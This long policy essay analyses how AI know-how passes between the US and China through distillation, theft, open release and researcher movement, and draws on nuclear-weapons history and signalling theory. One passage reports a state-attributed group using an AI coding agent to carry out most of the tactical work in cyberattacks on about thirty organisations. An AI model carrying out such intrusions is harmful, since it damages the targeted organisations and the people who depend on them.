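Chinese developers have perhaps a ninth of the computing power of American developers but are only months behind. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese progress into domestic ones, such as Chinese chips and talent, and ones derived from the United States, such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. American restrictions can cut off only the second group, so today's gap poorly predicts what they would achieve.

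A rival may discover the same methods independently. DeepSeek, for example, devised its own techniques for saving memory and training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that developers with few chips are unlikely to make such discoveries faster than those with many, because testing an idea takes a lot of computing power, and notes that OpenAI and Google made many of the most important advances. Still, a government can't prevent foreign researchers from making discoveries of their own. At most it could keep a new capability secret so that rivals don't know it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

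Published papers save rivals some of the work of discovery, so a review before publication would slow them down. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Withholding the details of a method may therefore delay rivals by months, but probably not years. Even with a complete description, a rival would have to train its own model, which Epoch supposes might take three months. American developers also read Chinese papers, and would be worse off if China began withholding them.

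Open release gives everyone the finished model, and a country that requires a licence to release weights can prevent such releases only within its own borders. An American licence requirement would not have stopped the Chinese developer Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2. China's draft export controls could slow such releases, which would also affect Americans. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

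The gap between open and closed models also depends on business decisions at a handful of companies. In May, the best open model, Kimi K2.6, trailed the best closed model by nearly 8 points on Epoch's scale. Meta's closed Muse Spark model scored about 155, and if Meta had released its weights, the gap would have been only about 4 points.

Intruders can steal the weights, or the code and notes behind them. There is little public evidence on how much theft has contributed to anyone's progress, but it is getting easier to attempt. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Better security for weights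 would make such theft harder, while a ban on foreign employees would do little to stop remote intruders.

The last route is distillation, for which a rival needs only access to the model's answers. The table shows which domestic restrictions bear on each route:

| Route | Restrictions that could slow it | Restrictions that would do little |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Secrecy about what the newest models can do | Travel approvals, staff vetting, security for weights |
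| Published papers | Review before publication, classification | Licences for weights, limits on customers |
| Open release | A licence for weights in the developer's own country | The same licence in any other country |
| Distillation | Delayed release, limits on who may use a model | Travel approvals, staff vetting |
| Theft by intrusion | Required security standards | Travel approvals, bans on foreign staff |

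Travel approvals slow none of these routes, so the case for them depends entirely on know-how that people carry with them.

### The distillation disputes

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. In July it said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time, and it competes with the companies it accused.

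OpenAI's models became a target too. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported on 28 October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra. RYT9, a Thai news site that summarised the report, says the models that benefited were Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. None of the three companies had commented. DeepSeek released its upgrade on 17 October, about six weeks after Astra came out. If the report is right, distillation can pass on some of a new model's ability far faster than the lags in the earlier table suggest.

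The public evidence makes it believable that these companies gained something. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with only about 4 billion. When they used R1's answers to train smaller models, the results depended on the subject:

| Model | Active parameters | Score on mathematics problems | Score on graduate-level science |
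|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled copy | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled copy | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled copy | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even a very small distilled copy of R1 kept most of its skill at mathematics but lost more than half of its science score. A rival can therefore copy a narrow skill with few resources, which is a problem if that skill is dangerous. For broad ability, Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer use several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, though it calls the evidence patchy.

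None of this establishes how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. The closest available estimate is from DeepSeek's researchers who, according to Parekh, reckoned in October that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. The estimate is second-hand, but the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models to each other.

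Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. These measures didn't stop all distillation if Astra helped to train two models that came out in October. An order like the one in June would block more because it would shut out every foreign customer, but a rival could still buy access through an American intermediary. The order would also cut off many customers who have never distilled anything.

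### How much delay a restriction buys

Suppose that followers are eight months behind the leaders and keep pace with them. In each calendar month, they make as much progress as the leaders do. A restriction then closes routes that supplied a quarter of the followers' progress, so they move at three quarters of their old speed. To match what the leaders can do today, they still have eight months' worth of progress to make, which now takes them:

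8 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 10.7 months

The restriction has added about 2.7 months. This assumes that it closes the routes completely on the first day, that the followers find no substitutes, and that progress from different routes simply adds up. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Months until the first follower catches up with today's leaders | Added delay in months |
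|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| The closed routes supplied a tenth of progress | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| The closed routes supplied half of progress | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Followers make up half of the loss in other ways | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| The restriction starts six months late | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| Another follower, nine months behind, never used the closed routes | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The last row is the most difficult for supporters of the restriction, because a capability spreads as soon as one other developer has it and releases it. The restriction therefore has to slow every close follower. Blocking distillation does little if one of them has been doing its own research.

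A restriction that stays in force delays followers more on capabilities that don't exist yet, because they keep falling further behind. If the leaders will achieve something in a year, the followers are 20 months of progress away from it, which would take them 26.7 months at the slower speed. They would then reach it 14.7 months after the leaders instead of eight. If the restriction also slowed the leaders by 10%, the gap would be 13.3 months. However, a year is a long time to assume that nobody adapts, and the followers would have every reason to find new routes.

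DeepSeek's estimate provides a rough check on the figure of a quarter. If the gap is six months now, distillation would have to account for a third of progress for the gap to widen to nine months immediately. If the gap is three months, distillation would have to account for two thirds. But if the researchers meant the gap a year from now, and it is about four and a half months today, a fifth would be enough. A quarter is therefore a reasonable guess for the effect of distillation alone, provided that someone can actually stop it.

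Even a correct average can mislead, because capabilities spread by different routes. Suppose a Chinese developer gets half of its progress in writing software attacks from a closed American model, but works out by itself how to make AI agents cooperate. On the assumptions above, cutting off its access would delay the attacks by eight months but would not delay the cooperating agents. If American officials saw the first result and applied the same restriction to the next model, the United States could lose as many customers and as much research as before without delaying the Chinese developer.

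## Whether restricting people slows the spread of know-how

The best evidence on whether know-how spreads through people comes from nuclear weapons, because several countries tried to build much the same bomb with different kinds of help. The Soviet Union used stolen documents, Britain had scientists who had worked on the original bomb, and France and China had very little help.

### Why a document may not be enough

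A person who watches someone ride a bicycle learns that it is possible, but not how to do it. Sociologists call this know-how tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that it is crucial to building a nuclear bomb. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories and compared their accounts with the history of the first bomb and later programmes. MacKenzie reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

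The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how hard the work would be. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff, many of whom worked on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

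Designers in the late 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which of the programs' predictions to trust. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee had tried to put this knowledge into a secret textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". Estimates of the number of good designers in the country ranged from about fifty to seventy.

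MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the skill might be lost even though the documents would survive, and a country that wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

There are good objections to this. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists. But most interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and simpler bombs allow more error. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California had young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought would probably work. They never had to build it, though,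 and the practical difficulties at Los Alamos arose mostly when people tried to build the bomb.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but rarely stops a determined state.

### What Fuchs and Khan took with them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the source of the "born secret" rule, also ended American nuclear cooperation with Britain. The most damaging leak had already happened in June 1945, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb.

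The Soviet Union and Britain then both set out to copy that bomb. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi:

| Country | Help with the design from an earlier programme | Years from start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's documents | 4 |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs | 5 |
| France | None known | 5 |
| China | A few papers that Soviet advisers left behind | About 9 |

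Even with Fuchs's diagram, Soviet scientists had to repeat the American calculations and experiments. Their chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months, and historians usually say one or two years. Even that may be too high, because the programme couldn't use a bomb design until it had found enough uranium and built reactors to make plutonium. The documents did let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches at once, since it knew which ones had worked.

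Britain's record weakens the case that people matter much more than documents. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb. It had fewer resources, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The British veterans also had gaps in their knowledge, because none of them had worked on every part of the bomb. They could list its components but didn't know how to make some of them. All the times in the table include the production of uranium or plutonium, so they don't show how long the design alone would have taken.

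Livermore is a cleaner test of how much experience matters, because it had the American stock of bomb material and could read Los Alamos's reports. Few of its staff had designed a weapon before, and its first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore had tried a new kind of core instead of copying a proven one, so inexperience only partly explains the failures.

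Mark and Scher suggest that the secrecy law may partly explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group is known to have one. Control of uranium and plutonium explains this at least as well. The nearest equivalent for AI is control of chips, which doesn't require a government to stop anyone from travelling.

A. Q. Khan's career is better evidence for restricting people. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs, the names of suppliers and experience of the work, and built an enrichment programme there. China reportedly also gave Pakistan a proven bomb design, but Pakistani scientists still needed several years to master it.

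Khan later sold nuclear equipment to Libya. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it without outside experts, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without a bomb. The comparison suggests that an expert is most valuable to a country that already has many trained people and will spend heavily. China's AI industry meets both conditions, but that also makes it less dependent on any one recruit.

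A country can sometimes keep experts away from a rival without using force. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners paid for civilian research to keep former weapons scientists employed at home. The programme did not reach all of them. Dennis cites a report that one former Soviet weapons scientist helped Iran with fast-acting detonators.

### Qian Xuesen's five years

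The United States once kept a leading scientist from going to China. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, had worked on American military projects and applied for citizenship. In 1950 officials withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist links, and he decided to return to China. Customs officers seized about 800 kilograms of his papers, but investigators found no secret documents among them.

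The government held Qian for about two weeks and then made him stay in the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that the secrets he knew would go out of date. It let him leave in 1955, during talks about American prisoners in China. The next year he became head of China's new missile research academy. He trained engineers and organised much of the programme, and in 1966 China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead.

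Critics of restrictions often cite Qian's case as a disaster that the United States brought on itself, and they are probably right about the decision to revoke his clearance. He had seemed ready to spend his life in America until officials, trying to protect secrets, shut him out of his work and pushed a gifted organiser towards a rival. The detention also achieved less than its supporters might have hoped, because rocket designs go out of date much faster than the ability to run a research programme.

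But the detention may have delayed China's missile program. China founded its missile academy only after Qian arrived, and it might have done so sooner if he had come in 1950. It might also have had to wait anyway, since it was about to enter the Korean War and had little of the necessary industry. China also had Soviet help. Its first missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one, and Soviet engineers had supplied the plans. Moreover, Qian is famous because he succeeded, and many scientists who returned to China in those years are not well known. His case shows that one person can matter a great deal, but it is poor evidence of how much know-how a typical engineer takes along.

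### Chip engineers in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, and Chinese companies have recruited their engineers for years. The best-known recruit is Liang Mong-song, a research director at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC who left in 2009 and later joined its South Korean rival Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker.

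SMIC began mass production of much more advanced chips in 2019, two years after Liang arrived. In a 2020 letter threatening to resign, he wrote that his team had done in three years what normally takes ten or more. He had an obvious reason to praise his own work, and SMIC also had generous state funding, foreign machines and many other experienced recruits. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of know-how moving with a person, and a court order that had ended in 2015 couldn't prevent it.

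Taiwan tightened its laws in 2022. Stealing certain core technologies for a foreign power can now bring up to 12 years in prison. People who work on those technologies with substantial government funding need approval to visit mainland China while they hold the job and for three years after they leave it. The travel rule probably doesn't cover most of TSMC's engineers, since the company pays for its own research.

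South Korea lets companies in strategic industries sign agreements with key specialists that limit their moves to foreign competitors. A company that fears a leak can also ask the government for a specialist's travel records. These powers are narrower than China's approvals for AI researchers because they depend on a contract or a defined technology rather than an official's view of a person's importance.

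It is hard to tell whether either country's rules work. South Korean police reported 12 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, but the increase could reflect more leaks or better policing. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese company. They said one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving. CXMT had become a serious competitor by then, so the laws had not kept it out of the market, though it might have advanced faster without them.

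The threat also comes from outside China. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets about TSMC's newest chips in a case that involved a Japanese equipment supplier, and a ban on trips to China would not have prevented that.

### Files and heads at AI companies

The leading American prosecution of an AI insider concerns copied files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then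 founded his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Ding received a sentence of one year less a day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing.

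It is unclear whether any rival gained from the theft. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes Ding's lawyer telling the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". In October the State Department nevertheless sanctioned his start-up and four companies and funds from the Chinese investment group MiraclePlus.

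A travel ban would not have stopped Ding from copying the files, because he uploaded them from his work laptop, but better monitoring might have. Prosecutors said that he pasted the material into a note-taking program and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection, and that a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. Requiring staff to report foreign travel and checking that they do might have exposed him without stopping anyone else from travelling.

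In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device was meant to record conversations, which encrypting files and limiting outgoing data would not protect. Searching rooms for listening devices would protect them, but a travel ban would again do little, since a recording can leave the country without the person who made it.

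Ordinary job changes probably move far more know-how than theft does. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Neither move was a crime. An engineer may not take a former employer's secrets, but she still remembers which experiments failed, and it is often impossible to distinguish a secret from her general skill. Outsiders can't tell how much ByteDance and Tencent gained from these hires, because both companies were also buying chips and hiring many other people.

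Within the United States, AI developers often hire from each other. California, where most of them are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Michigan also refused until 1985, when it accidentally repealed its ban on enforcing them. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8% less often than inventors in states that still had a ban, so legal limits keep some people in place. But later research by Marx and other colleagues found that Michigan also lost inventors to states that didn't enforce such agreements, and that the most productive were especially likely to go. A national exit ban stops people already in the country from leaving, but it can't bring in people who have chosen to live elsewhere.

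### One trick or a whole team

How much a travel restriction achieves depends on how many people know a method and how many of them a rival needs. Suppose that 200 engineers know how to train a new kind of model, and that each has a 2% chance of moving to a foreign rival in a given year. A restriction then stops nine out of ten of these moves, which lowers the chance to 0.2%. If the engineers decide independently, these are the chances that a rival gets what it needs within the year:

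| What the rival needs | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 98.2% | 33.0% |
| Five engineers | 37.1% | Under 0.01% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A restriction works best against know-how that is spread across a team, like the skills at Los Alamos that no single British scientist had, and worst against a trick that anyone who knows it could explain in a conversation. If 2,000 engineers know the trick, the chance that at least one of them takes it abroad is 98.2% even with the restriction.

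The calculation overestimates the restriction's effect in two ways. First, engineers often leave in groups to start a company together, and a rival can recruit people over several years. Second, engineers can help a rival without moving. A machinist has to stand next to an apprentice, but AI engineers do most of their work on a screen and can share it in a video call. A travel ban slows the long, close collaboration that teaches someone a difficult skill, but it doesn't stop engineers from passing on a clever idea in a short conversation.

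### When AI does the research

AI now writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research, so some of the know-how that engineers once held may now be in models. Other skills have also moved from people to machines. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but today laboratories buy a machine.

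Buying machines has not always been enough. In the 1970s and 1980s Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs useful for designing nuclear weapons. By 1991 it had produced at least five bomb designs but no bomb. A lack of skilled people held it back, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount, although Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981. Iraq's experience is a weaker guide to AI than it first appears, because an AI agent, unlike a furnace, can explain its work, notice a mistake and try again.

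AI agents also write a lot down, and a team of them may leave a full record of what it tried and why it stopped. An engineer who leaves a company takes her memory of failed experiments with her. Agents' records turn this tacit knowledge into files that a thief can copy quickly. A developer that relies on agents therefore has more reason to guard its weights and research logs, and a government has less reason to stop researchers from leaving the country.

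A departing engineer may also take less with her. If she did her best work with an unreleased model and thousands of chips, she loses access to both when she resigns. She may also lose some of her skill through lack of practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expect of bomb designers who stop designing.

Human expertise will probably matter longest in decisions that AI agents can't easily learn to make by trial and error. Agents can practise on huge numbers of small experiments, but they get little practice at the largest scale, where many promising methods fail, because a developer can afford very few training runs of that size. Weapons designers also had a limited number of expensive tests, and their judgment stayed valuable through decades of better computers. A few people who have managed several of the largest training runs may still know things that aren't recorded in any log.

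That would make China's practice of choosing individuals by their importance more sensible than a ban on a whole nationality. It still wouldn't justify stopping them from taking a holiday abroad, since they could pass on a secret by phone and a week is too short to train a rival's team. A limit on where they work next would fit the danger better. Google DeepMind, for example, has reportedly used agreements in Britain that keep some departing researchers from joining a competitor for up to a year while it keeps paying them. If rivals are six to nine months behind, much of what such a researcher knew about particular methods would be out of date by the time she started her new job. Her judgment would stay useful for longer, as Qian's did, and only a permanent restriction would keep it from a rival.

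## What restrictions reveal about a government's confidence and fear

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, came across recent foreign science journals. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger, so he looked for news of nuclear research. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he found no articles on the subject and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin and urged him to build one too.

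American physicists had held back their papers to keep Germany from learning of their findings. The gap in the journals gave the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov good reason to think that someone was trying to make an atomic bomb, though it didn't show him how to make one. It wasn't proof, since many physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, and would have published less anyway.

His letter probably didn't start the Soviet programme. The historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* that by October 1941 a spy had already passed Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, thought that material from this group of spies was suspiciously good and might be a trap. Stalin didn't order a project until September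 1942, after he received separate intelligence about German work.

Beria had some reason for doubt, because an enemy can forge a report much more easily than it can get a whole field of scientists to stop publishing as a deception.

Restrictions on AI researchers can reveal information in the same way. Suppose eight people from one Chinese company have papers at NeurIPS, and the three who work on the same project all stay home. A foreign analyst might guess that officials consider the project important. China could hide this by also keeping unimportant researchers home, but that would frustrate many more people.

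### Confidence and three kinds of fear

Some observers see the Chinese and American restrictions as a sign of confidence, meaning that the government thinks it has something worth stealing. Others see fear of rivals, of losing talented people, or of the technology itself. A government can feel all of these at once, since believing it has something worth stealing gives it a reason to fear theft.

The Next Web comes closest to reading China's travel curbs as a sign of confidence. It argues that they make sense to Beijing because Chinese models have nearly caught up and more talent is staying at home. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in mid-2023. China also now has know-how that Americans didn't teach it. In Brookings' view, people who never left the country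 build China's frontier AI, which fits The Next Web's reading, though Brookings doesn't interpret the curbs itself.

American officials also seem to have thought they had something worth stealing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had little reason to worry about Chinese military intelligence using Anthropic's models if he believed China already had equally good ones.

His letter is also the clearest American example of fear of rivals. A day before he sent it, Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argued that American policy now had to focus on not falling behind China. Its main remedy was to attract more foreign talent, which the order made harder.

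Several observers think China fears rivals too. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by ABC News, took the new exit rules as a sign that China is serious about keeping key technology and expertise in the country. The Wall Street Journal's early report on the travel warnings mentioned a fear that American companies would acquire valuable Chinese technology. Chinese officials may also worry about what their own companies send abroad. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September that China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

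Fear of losing people differs from fear of losing secrets, because an engineer who emigrates is a loss even if she never reveals a secret. In *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, Morales attributes China's curbs to the fear of losing people. He cites the enormous pay that AI specialists can get abroad, including one founder's claim that a social media giant offered $1.25 billion over about four years. Bloomberg's report of alarm among officials after the sale of Manus partly supports his explanation.

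Some Americans have the same fear about their own scientists. *Brain Scanning*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US military's National Defense University, warns that researchers are leaving for China because they are disappointed with American funding and promotion, have better opportunities there, or are coerced. It proposes that the United States track and analyse these moves.

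Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, wants Western governments to treat "flight risk" as real when they decide who gets elite training or access to frontier models. One of his examples is Charles Lieber, a Harvard scientist who is rebuilding his research in Shenzhen after an American court sentenced him for hiding his links to a Chinese recruitment programme. Yen opposes copying China's travel controls, but thinks governments could ask for repayment or a cooling-off period from people whose training the public paid for. Concern about flight risk doesn't explain the June 2026 order, which took models away from foreign engineers but left them free to emigrate.

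Chinese officials explaining the draft export controls and American officials explaining the June order have both said that they fear the technology itself. These fears may be genuine, but officials would have reason to mention them even if they weren't, because preventing a disaster sounds better than beating a competitor.

RUSI argues that Washington made an example of Anthropic to show how much control it could exert over any AI company, an explanation of the American measures that involves neither confidence nor fear of this kind. After meeting business leaders at the G7 summit in June, President Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, although the order was still in force. His statement is hard to reconcile with the view that the order reflected an urgent fear of the company's models, but he may have been talking about its dispute with the Pentagon.

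### Why costs say more than words

Political scientists have long studied how one government can work out what another intends. In a 1970 book, Robert Jervis separated *signals* from *indices*. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, explains that signals are statements of intention that anyone can easily make. Indices are evidence that is hard to fake, either because faking it would require too great a sacrifice or because it is too closely tied to what the government is. A speech about peaceful AI is a signal, while the absence of papers from the journals Flyorov read was closer to an index, because faking it would have meant giving up a great deal of open research.

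In July 2026, China's President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, while his premier signed the new exit rules and officials were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. The exit rules are stronger evidence than Xi's speech. But Chinese companies also kept releasing powerful models for anyone to download, which is hard to fake and supports what Xi said.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a signal credible. A leader can *sink costs* by spending money immediately, for example to move troops, or *tie hands* by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. In the AI industry, a government that paid for heavily guarded data centres would be sinking costs. Microsoft tied its hands in 2025 when it publicly promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services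 in Europe.

In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He acknowledges that real governments don't always behave as the model predicts.

Some evidence suggests that politicians understand these signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, in which both kinds of signal made a country seem more determined. How much the politicians believed the same signal depended on their general views about foreign policy.

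In separate work, Yarhi-Milo argues that political leaders tend to rely on vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies rely more on things they can count. An American president who has met Xi might therefore trust his assurances while American analysts count Chinese engineers' cancelled trips.

This theory is less useful for identifying motives, because the losses a government accepts to impose a restriction show how much it cares but not why. A confident government and a frightened one might both accept large losses to keep the same engineer. The theory also applies only to losses that officials expected. The June order was very expensive for American businesses, but only because Anthropic shut down its models for everybody, which Lutnick may not have foreseen.

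China's travel approvals are poor signals because officials tried to keep them quiet. But they are better evidence than public restrictions of what officials want, since a government has little reason to adopt a measure for show if it hopes nobody will notice it.

### What East Germany's wall adds

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by a company or a state can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. He thought exit often weakens voice, because the people most willing to complain may be the first to leave.

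By 1961, more than two and a half million people had left East Germany for West Germany, many of them young and well educated. The East German government then built the Berlin Wall. Because so many people were already leaving, the decision to build it was strong evidence that the government was afraid of losing more of its people.

In 1989 Hungary opened its border, and East Germans began to escape through it. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, found that exit (the flight of some citizens) and voice (huge protests by others) together brought down the government. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, developed a fuller theory, in which departures can encourage protest by revealing how unhappy people are, but too many departures break up the groups of friends and neighbours who would otherwise protest together.

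Hirschman called the end of East Germany the "ultimate penalty" for suppressing exit and voice for so long. Thompson (1996), in *Why and How East Germans Rebelled*, thinks this underestimates the government's problem. East Germans could move to a bigger, richer and more democratic German state next door, so their government could survive only by keeping them in. On Thompson's account, the government's fear of letting people leave was justified, and the wall worked as long as it stayed closed.

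China's situation is much less desperate than East Germany's was. West Germany treated East Germans as citizens, whereas a Chinese engineer needs a visa to work in California. China also introduced its travel approvals while the share of Chinese-educated researchers working at home was rising. Officials have some reason to worry about those who go, since most of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed in the United States stayed there. But a travel restriction is evidence of what officials fear, and it doesn't show that researchers want to leave.

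Hirschman's theory also suggests a drawback that officials may overlook, which is that complaints work less well when the person complaining can't easily leave. A leading engineer in Hangzhou may think her company is wasting its chips on a bad project. Her managers have a strong reason to listen if she might take a job in Singapore next month, but less reason if she needs official permission to go.

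### How much the bare fact reveals

Suppose an observer thinks that a government is equally likely to be mainly fearful or mainly confident. Suppose also that fearful governments restrict their AI researchers 80% of the time and confident ones 60%. Out of 100 governments of each kind, 80 fearful ones and 60 confident ones would impose restrictions. If the observer learns only that a government has done so, the chance that it is fearful is:

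80 ÷ (80 + 60) ≈ 57%

The restriction raises the chance that the government is fearful from 50% to only 57%, because confident governments impose restrictions nearly as often. The observer would learn more from a government that left its researchers alone. Only 20 fearful governments and 40 confident ones would do that, so the chance that the government is fearful would fall to 33%.

Details can tell the observer much more. The next table adds two of them, with percentages that are also invented:

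| What the observer learns | How often it is true of fearful governments | How often it is true of confident governments | Chance that this government is fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| It restricts researchers | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| It restricts their families too | 30% of those that restrict | 10% of those that restrict | 80% |
| It still allows open release of models | 40% of those that restrict | 80% of those that restrict | 67% |

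The rule about families has a large effect because a fearful government is three times as likely to impose one as a confident government. The effect would be smaller if the observer were unsure that the rule existed. For example, if 5% of governments without such a rule were falsely reported to have one, the 80% in the table would fall to about 75%.

The calculation treats the details as independent. If secretive governments tend both to hide their rules and to avoid court review, an observer who counts these as two separate clues will become too confident. The choice between fear and confidence is also too simple, because a government can feel both. An observer could, however, do the same calculation separately for each kind of fear.

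People's starting opinions matter as well. An analyst who was 90% sure that China was fearful would be 92% sure after hearing about a restriction, while one who was 10% sure would rise only to 13%. Jervis found that political leaders tend to see what they expect to see, so both analysts might also conclude that the news had confirmed their view.

### Details that separate the readings

Five details of the Chinese and American measures help distinguish confidence from the different kinds of fear. The judgements in the table are inferences, since neither government has explained its motives in these terms. The American columns cover the June 2026 order.

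| Detail | China | What it suggests | United States | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published or quiet | Quiet travel approvals, published exit rules | Fear of losing people, weakly | Private letter that Anthropic disclosed the same day | Little |
| Narrow or broad | Selected researchers, founders and executives | Confidence that they know something valuable | Two models, but all foreign nationals | Fear of these models and of rivals |
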